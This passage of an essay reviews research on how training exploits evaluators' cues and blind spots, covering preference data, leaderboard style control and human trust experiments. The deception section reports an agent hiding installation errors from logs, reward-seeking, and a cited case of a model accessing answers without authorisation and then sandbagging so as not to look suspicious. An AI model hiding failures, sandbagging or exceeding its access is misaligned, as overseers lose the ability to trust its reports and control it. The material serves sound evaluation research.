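A language model doesn't pay for a cue the way a student pays tuition for a degree. The closest equivalent is how hard it is for training to produce the cue without the quality, and for many cues this is easy. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on models that reason about law, describes an automatic check that accepts a case citation if its volume, year and page fall within the known bounds for American law reports. An invented case passes if its numbers are in range, so the paper recommends the check only as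 a quick filter before a database search. The search makes citations harder to fake because only real cases pass it, but a real case may still be irrelevant to the argument.

A cue can stop being informative once it becomes easy to produce, as happened with cover letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, workers who tailored their applications to the job put in more effort and were more likely to complete the work. Employers favored tailored applications. One standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Once models could write such applications, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

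Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without written applications. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation held everything else about the market constant, so these estimates isolate the effect of losing the signal and don't describe hiring today.

Making writing easier doesn't always have this effect. Bo Cowgill's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* concludes that generative AI makes signals less informative under some conditions and reveals skill more clearly under others. By Spence's logic, a signal's value depends on how much harder it is for bad applicants to produce than for good ones, and a tool that helps the good ones more can widen that gap.

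A cue also stays informative under optimization if it is part of the quality itself. When a user asks for a summary of under 200 words, a model that has learned to stay under 200 words has learned part of the task. Passing tests only partly fits this description, because each passed test is a piece of working behaviour, but code can also recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs without computing anything. If the developer keeps some tests hidden from the model, the easiest way to pass them may be to write correct code.

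### Errors that survive review

So far, the evaluator has judged work by a cue that correlates with quality. Reviewers of code or research more often look for faults, and training can exploit that habit too. Suppose a model's work contains 100 errors, of which 80 are easy to see and 20 are hard to see. If reviewers catch 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, they miss 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones. Hard errors then make up 69% of the errors that remain, up from 20%.

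Review has improved this piece of work, but its effect on the next one depends on what the model learns from the verdicts. If the model simply stops making the errors that reviewers caught, its next piece contains 26 errors, and the same reviewers, with the same skill, catch 35% of them instead of 74%. If it still makes 100 errors, but in the proportions that got through, reviewers will miss about 65. The errors become harder to find in both cases, but the work becomes less reliable only in the second.

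In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of that research. The agents' work would feed into an overall assessment of whether the next, more capable agent is safe to deploy, and specifically whether it is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages anything.

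Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is inferring behaviour in real use from a test of honesty in an artificial setting. If people reward agents for research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will be the kinds people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals the test to the model. They may produce so much work that reviewers hurry. And because copies of one model share their training, ten papers supporting the same conclusion may all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

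Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that science has often recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that an aether carried light waves, until later experiments and theory led them to give up the idea. Safety researchers may not be able to correct a mistake in time, because a wrong assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

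Bowkis and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how many errors get past reviewers. The faults they cite in current models, such as convincing but false proofs, were all caught, and they say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The concern is strongest for tasks where human approval is the only training signal. If agents learn mainly from experiments with indisputable outcomes, hidden errors lose much of their advantage.

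### Seeing only part of the work

Even a perfectly careful evaluator can reward the wrong thing if they can't see all of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, the evaluator sees a record of what an agent did, such as a log, forms a belief about what happened, and compares pieces of work by how good they probably are given that belief. Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited data, it then finds the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator.

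For any piece of work, let the overestimate be the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimate the amount by which it looks worse. One of the two is always zero. It follows that

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}$$

When the best-looking behaviour is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not look the best, the best-looking one has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the best-looking behaviour. This difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the best-looking behaviour must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimate deceptive inflation and the smaller underestimate overjustification, because in the second case the agent gives up real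 value to make its work look better.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent fails to install a piece of software. It can discard the error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. The evaluator then finds nothing in the log about that software, and can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely, it rates the hidden failure higher than a visible one, so training favours hiding.

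An evaluator's suspicion can also lead to wasted effort. A successful installation may produce no message, so an agent facing a distrustful evaluator learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour proving how much work got done.

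The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines the record, and that the evaluator chooses more consistently than real people do. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to fare at least as badly. Collecting more ratings of the same logs won't help, because the result holds even with unlimited comparisons. Knowing what evaluators infer from each log would sometimes help. In the long-log example, a training method with that knowledge could work out what the evaluator values. In the hidden-error example it could not, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command would have discarded errors.

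### Exploitation with and without intent

None of these examples requires a model that wants to mislead anyone. *Hostile Epistemology*, a 2022 address by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, makes the same point about people and their surroundings. It studies how environments exploit the weak points of minds that must take shortcuts because they can't investigate everything. An environment can be hostile without any intent, as a thorn bush is. A food company that keeps whichever recipe sells best may end up exploiting people's taste for sugar and salt, even if nobody there set out to do so.

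Nguyen suggests that people often stop inquiring when a subject feels clear. This feeling usually accompanies real understanding, so stopping there is reasonable. But someone who doesn't have to get the facts right can optimize for the feeling alone, much as a fast-food chain that ignores nutrition can optimize for taste. Similarly, training a model only on approval can optimize its outputs for the feeling of clarity alone wherever raters can't check the facts.

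Changing the shortcut may help only temporarily. Nguyen avoids drinks with beautiful labels, reasoning that the best small producers care little about design. Nguyen predicts that marketers will respond with carefully designed plain labels, and that this contest will never end. Spence's model gives some reason to be less pessimistic, since most of Nguyen's examples are easy to imitate. A plain label costs a bad distiller nothing, but a blind tasting would be much harder to fake.

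A model can come to exploit its evaluators by three routes, which may produce exactly the same answers during training. One is selection, which can happen without the model intending to exploit evaluators or even knowing they exist. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that training strengthens a pattern in a model to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. For example, evaluators approve of answers with sources, so training strengthens whatever in the model produces sources.

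Another route is a learned tendency to please the grader, which may be a person, a reward model or an automatic test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a tendency could spread because it earns reward on many tasks, while a habit of naming sources earns it only on some. In the toy simulation of *Physics of RL*, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely to prevail.

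The remaining route is deliberate deception, in which the model knows that its work is wrong or forbidden and acts so that the evaluator will believe otherwise. It may do this for the reward or to protect some other goal, for example by behaving well so that developers won't modify it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

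The right remedy depends on how the model came to use the cue. If selection alone has attached a cue to wrong answers, a developer can penalize wrong answers that carry the cue, and the habit should weaken. A model that aims to please its grader may instead learn what the new check covers, comply there, and keep the habit wherever it predicts no check. A model that deceives to protect another goal has no reason to keep satisfying evaluators once they can no longer affect it.

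When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that optimizes for the task and one that optimizes for the grade behave the same way, so ordinary test results can't distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and measured how far their behaviour diverged. In a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, without safety training, one copy broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time and the other 9%.

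## What raters reward: evidence from preference records

A model can exploit its evaluators only through cues that they reward. Researchers can identify these cues from large collections of past ratings, without asking the raters. But these collections rarely include an independent check of the answers, so they show what people approved of but not whether they were right.

### Working back from ratings to cues

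Psychologists call this method policy capturing. The researcher takes many judgements, measures features of the items judged, and uses regression to find the feature weights that best reproduce the judgements. In the lens model, these are the judge's own weights.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares long answers with short ones only when they answer the same prompt and were rated by the same person, because some questions need long answers and some people give high ratings to everything. The data come from PRISM, the collection that includes the question about the South African president. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 participants.

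A program measured twelve features of each answer, such as its word count and its number of lists. Chen and colleagues then fitted this equation:

$$\text{rating} = \text{conversation} + \text{model} + \text{position} + \sum_k \text{weight}_k \times \text{feature}_k + \text{error}$$

The conversation term accounts for whatever the answers to one prompt share, such as the difficulty of the prompt and the generosity of the rater. The model term accounts for how much people liked a given model overall, and the position term accounts for any preference for an answer's place on the screen. A feature's weight is then how many extra points went with having more of that feature, with the other eleven held constant.

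| Feature | Rating points for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Closeness in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off or repeated text | +1.58 |
| Caution and caveat phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

One standard deviation here is roughly how far an answer typically lies from the average for its prompt. Length had the largest weight, but 5.56 points is modest compared with the 52 points between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Model and position alone explained about 20% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised that to 26%, so these features don't capture most of what people responded to.

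PRISM dates from late 2023, and half of its answers had 57 words or fewer, so the weights are evidence about raters and not about current models. Extra length may also help less when an answer is already long. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. The median answer was 691 tokens (words or word fragments) long. An increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

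### What raters say they value

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. Nobody asked them about length, formatting or refusals, but these features explained the ratings at least as well as the text measures Chen and colleagues designed to match the surveyed qualities.

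Chen and colleagues tested whether people who say they value a quality more also give more weight to signs of it. They used a text measure as a sign of each of seven qualities, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for factuality. Averaged over the seven, one standard deviation more stated importance raised the weight by 0.09 points, an effect they could not distinguish from zero.

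That could mean that people have little insight into their own judgements, or that the text measures were poor. To find out, Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' impressions of each model. Stated priorities now mattered, with a corresponding average of 0.93 points. People who cared most about creativity, for instance, tended to favour models that others found creative. When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, the average fell to about zero, so the result doesn't just reflect a liking for good models. Averaging many people's impressions also removes noise, which may explain part of the improvement over the text measures.

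People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to that impression. A rater can therefore sincerely reward factuality while judging it partly by length. Asking raters for their reasons wouldn't reveal this, because the reasons PRISM participants gave closely followed how they had perceived the answer and were only weakly related to its measurable features.

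Specific requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The program that searched participants' comments found that 7% had asked for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones, but it missed most of the requests that a human reader found. Knowing about such requests improved the accuracy of predicting people's choices by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. About six conversations per person were too few to estimate anyone's individual taste well.

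A developer who wants to know whether raters favour length should therefore look at their ratings. A survey of their values won't show it.

### When is a weight on length a mistake?

A longer answer may include a step or an exception that the shorter one leaves out, so rewarding length can be reasonable. A positive weight on length doesn't show that raters judged badly, and neither does a high rate of choosing the longer answer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, ten AI agents each trained a chat model, and visitors voted between the models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner.

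Suppose someone fully checked 100 such pairs and found the longer answer better in 60. Two groups of raters could each choose the longer answer 72 times and still differ greatly in skill.

| | Chose the longer answer when it was better (60 pairs) | Chose the longer answer when it was worse (40 pairs) | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 22 | 68 |
| Group B | 43 | 29 | 54 |

Group A chooses the longer answer much more often when it is the better one. Group B chooses it about 72% of the time in both columns, and would be right more often, 60 times, if it always chose the longer answer. Without the full check, the two groups' records look the same. The useful comparison is therefore between cases where the cue points to the better answer and cases where it points to the worse one. Chen and colleagues couldn't make this comparison for length because nobody had independently checked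 whether the PRISM answers were correct.

People don't seem to reward length blindly. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. The weight on length was 0.33 overall but only 0.16 when the user wanted to look up a single fact, where extra text has less to add. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, the longer answer won just 51% of comparisons. The annotators had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have made them less likely to favor longer answers. But half of the answer pairs differed by three tokens or fewer, so there was often little difference in length to reward.

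### Citations that don't support the claim

Researchers can do part of the check for citations by opening the cited pages. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model do this for about 800 conversations, splitting each answer into claims and labelling each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They estimated how much each kind of citation counted in people's votes. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no clear effect.

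People rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones, which resembles Group B. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model did the labelling and an answer with many loosely related sources might be better in other ways that users noticed. The votes also didn't measure correctness. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties. Still, if users had checked sources before voting, one would expect a clear gap between the weights for good and irrelevant citations.

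Researchers judging scientific answers behaved differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers voted on answers to scientific questions, and 169 from ResearchQA, judged by 31 doctoral-level annotators. Both groups had access to the cited sources. Hou and colleagues measured the number of citations and their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources and low when it cites the same few repeatedly.

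| One standard deviation more of | Change in chance of winning, SciArena | Change in chance of winning, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations missing from the text or the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |

Two differences between the studies may explain why Miroyan and colleagues found instead that more citations helped. Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, so their result for the number of citations mostly reflects repeated citations of the same sources. The raters also differed. A researcher who knows the literature can see when a reference adds nothing, and may find a long string of them tiresome to read. The ResearchQA figures come from a small sample and only two models, so their exact size is unreliable.

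Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four AI judges, which saw the text but could not open the sources. On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points among the AI judges, compared with 1.8 points among people. On ResearchQA, the AI judges did not share people's strong dislike of mismatched reference lists. When the researchers scrambled the words of cited titles or changed publication years, the judges' preference for the altered answer dropped by 6 to 20 points. A wrong but possible past year lowered it more than a future year, although the future year was obviously false. Swapping the links so that titles led to the wrong pages lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may therefore change which cues earn reward.

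### Agreement with the user

People naturally like answers that agree with them, since those answers are likely to seem right. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and suggested that human preference data might reward it. A later study by Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers were slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones in four datasets.

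But agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. The paper used three sets of human preferences. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers who pretended to be the user, Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users on their own questions, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader, which matched the majority of human labels in 92% of test cases, rated how far each answer went along with the user's claim.

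The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

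In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Raters' overall preference for agreement is small, and part of it comes from cases where the user was right. On invalid moral claims, Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured agreement much less on invalid moral claims than on contested ones. Chatbot Arena users favoured it more on the invalid claims, as one would expect if they liked agreement for its own sake.

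Chatbot Arena is also the only one of the three datasets in which people judged answers to their own questions. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister may want support in a way that a paid annotator does not. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including their prompts and instructions, so this explanation is only a guess. As the consequences of the claim grew, the lean towards agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

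Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these records weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. However, they add that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and a model may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general. The error then arises in training because the set of cases is unbalanced, even though the ratings are sound. They suggest auditing preference data for the validity of users' claims and rebalancing it before training.

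### Adjusting leaderboards for style

Public leaderboards have had to decide how to handle these preferences. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. A model that writes long, well-formatted answers can therefore climb the ranking without being more accurate.

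LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here z measures how much more of a style feature answer A has, and γ is the weight that voters give it. LMSYS included four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. Fitting the formula estimates the ratings and style weights together, and the ratings then describe how models would compare if their answers had the same style.

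In 2024, length had a weight of 0.249. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time. The other three weights were at most 0.031. Controlling for these seemingly small effects changed some models' ranks considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Huang and colleagues report that style control has been the default on Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company went back to unadjusted ratings by default for models that search the web, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had just been using. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*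 describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

Adjusting for style can change which model ranks first. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, NVIDIA's version of the model had a rating of 1,182 and the best version trained by an agent had 1,161. With style control, they were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

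Each feature's own contribution is much harder to determine, because long answers tend to have more bold text, headers and lists. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis of Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when they considered it alone. That fell to 19% after they added the other formatting features, and to 11% after they added length and measures of language. Huang and colleagues got different weights from two rounds of votes on the same website, with lists weighted most in the first round and length in the second.

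Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the ranking for style brings it closer to seven benchmarks that measure ability without relying on votes. It should if style only distorts people's judgement. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and covered 38 of the models, the correlation with the ranking was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though never by enough to rule out chance. So there is no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, and it may discard real information along with the bias, because good models may also organise their answers well. Benchmarks are limited too, since they mostly score the final answer and give no credit for a clear explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues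 recommend publishing both rankings.

In Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning among people who voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds among those who had continued the conversation. The weight on varied vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading, hardly changed. This may be because bold text impresses people mainly at first glance and matters less as they learn more about the answers. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or habits from the start. Settling this would take an experiment in which people see the same content with and without bold text.

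## Which cues change a verdict: controlled experiments

Experimenters can show people the same answer with and without some feature and see whether their verdicts change. By using questions whose correct answers they know, experimenters can also measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. This is rarely possible with preference records.

### Length, confidence and tone

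Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, using only its explanation. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and few participants knew enough to check the exam answers. People rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models assigned the right answer a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the information in the models' probabilities.

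A second experiment varied the explanations' stated certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and their length, from about nine words to around 100. People believed confident answers more than hesitant ones, and long explanations more than short ones. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate in pairs of right and wrong answers was 54% with long explanations and 57% with short ones.

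Stated confidence can be more useful if it follows the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the two matched. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this using existing responses rather than running a new trial. An evaluator who reads "I am sure" can't see whether the wording matches the model's real confidence.

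An earlier experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with their own markings of a sample. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in other answers too. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. The researchers' markings are not an independent standard, and the models are old, but the result agrees with Steyvers and colleagues' finding on confident wording.

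Hosking and colleagues also mixed in answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression of the answers seems to have lowered their factuality ratings.

### Visible reasoning and sources

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and products often show users some version of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. Each participant saw the answers in one of five formats.

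| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures for full reasoning don't support this, because full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion better. Only the summary and the two-sided format both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the two-sided format lowered the latter more. But with 25 people per format, each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, and chance could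 easily produce gaps of up to 14 points.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran a larger test with 752 people. Participants played hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company had hired. In the second half, they could see each candidate's personality-fit score, which counted most in the true outcome. The experimenters told them that the model lacked this score, so they had a good reason to overrule the model. Participants decided alone first, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again.

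In that half, people's final decisions agreed with the model 77.3% of the time without visible reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 points when the reasoning was hidden, 16.2 points when people saw the brief version and 15.0 points when they saw the long one. People still made good use of the score, but seeing the reasoning reduced its benefit. Unlike in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the length of the reasoning made no difference.

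People may also judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 experiment with errors planted in models' reasoning, people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the verdict. The more they agreed, the fewer errors they noticed. But the causation could also run the other way, since someone who misses an error has less reason to disagree.

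Sources have mixed effects on trust and reliance. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that sources raised trust on factual or technical questions, but that people largely ignored them on subjective ones.

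People may change how much they say they trust a model without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in an answer about research papers to their evidence. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the model with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a modest change.

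### Errors that people catch, and the time they take

The kind of error can matter as much as the presentation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors in the figures.

People caught 82% of misread numbers, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could not spot without understanding the reporting rules. In one table the figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. Each rate is based on very few tables, so the exact figures may not apply to other work.

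At these rates, if a batch's errors were half misread numbers and half conceptual, almost four fifths of the errors left after review would be conceptual.

General carelessness doesn't explain the pattern well. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, nor did it matter whether the first three figures were correct or incorrect. When people had to supply the right value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, but their accuracy hardly changed. People who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

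The total time participants spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but again rejected more correct figures. People chose their own pace and may have slowed down from care or from confusion, so neither result shows what would happen if an employer halved the time allowed.

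There is less evidence from experiments that impose time limits. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, which found that people rely more on an AI's initial suggestion when they have less time to decide. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had enough time to write an essay with people who did not. Having a model from the start improved essays when time was short but tended to make them worse when time was sufficient. The study measured essays and recall, so it doesn't show how a deadline affects the approval of wrong answers.

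People may also spend less time checking a plan if the assistant first asks about their preferences. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant recommended plans to 180 people for tasks such as buying a smart lock. It first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. This group spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a plan, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52% of plans that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% in the other group, and 76% of plans that met them all, compared with 61%.

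Part of this increase may be reasonable, because the questions let the assistant fit its plans to people's tastes. But a better fit can't justify accepting a plan that breaks a requirement. People were also more likely to accept a broken requirement if the assistant had asked about that part of the plan (60%) than if it hadn't (43%). For example, someone who had said they would install a lock themselves might accept a two-week delivery despite needing the lock within one week. The plan followed the preference they had just given, which may have made that part feel settled.

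### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Someone who knows that a model is usually right can defer to it, which means accepting an answer because the model gave it, without judging the content. Psychologists also describe two biases that can lead to the same verdict. Automation bias is a tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information against it. Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, wherever the belief came from.

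Deference isn't necessarily a bias. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report that researchers commonly count any adoption of a wrong output as overreliance. This counts some sensible decisions as failures, because a person with no better information may do best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. To demonstrate a bias, researchers have to show that the person could have done better with the evidence available.

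In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) designed a task where it was hard to do better than accept an AI model's answers. They gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone, questioned an OpenAI model, and then answered again. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

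Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *m* the model's. If their errors are independent and they disagree on a two-choice question, the odds that the model is right are

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{h(1-m)}$$

These odds favour the model whenever *m* is greater than *h*. Participants were right 55% of the time alone, so in a disagreement the model had about a 71% chance of being right. A person should have overruled it only on questions where their own chance of being right was above 75%. Even when participants said they were not just guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time. Before questioning the model, most of them had no better rule available than to accept its answer.

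After questioning it, they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. To see why checking didn't pay, let *d* be the share of wrong answers that a person catches and *f* the share of right answers that they wrongly reject. On a two-choice question, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so

$$\text{accuracy with checking} = m(1-f) + (1-m)d$$

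This exceeds *m*, the accuracy of pure deference, only if

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

If a model is right three times in four, people can improve on its accuracy only if they are more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, or about 38%. Judging from their overall score, they rejected about 18% of its right answers, so the ratio was only about 2.1.

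The required ratio rises as models improve. At 95% accuracy it is 19, so a careful reviewer who rejects a few good answers can easily score worse than someone who approves everything. But if a false approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the required ratio falls to 1.9, and checking as well as these participants did would be just barely worthwhile.

An evaluator who always defers to a model cannot reveal its errors, however accurate deferring makes their verdicts. They approve every answer, whether the model is right 75% of the time or 60%, so neither a developer nor a reward model can learn from the verdicts which answers are wrong.

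### Hearing both sides

Before the conversation, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants arguments that the model had written for both answers. This resembles a single round of debate, a proposed method for supervising AI. Questioning the model multiplied the odds that participants gave to its direct answer by about five on average in the group without the arguments, and by about three in the group with them.

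Those who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% in the other group, but they did not improve significantly more from their first answers. Reading both sides reduced the influence of the model's answers, and the researchers found no clear evidence that it did so more for wrong answers than for right ones. When most of the answers are right, making people trust all of them less may bring little overall benefit.

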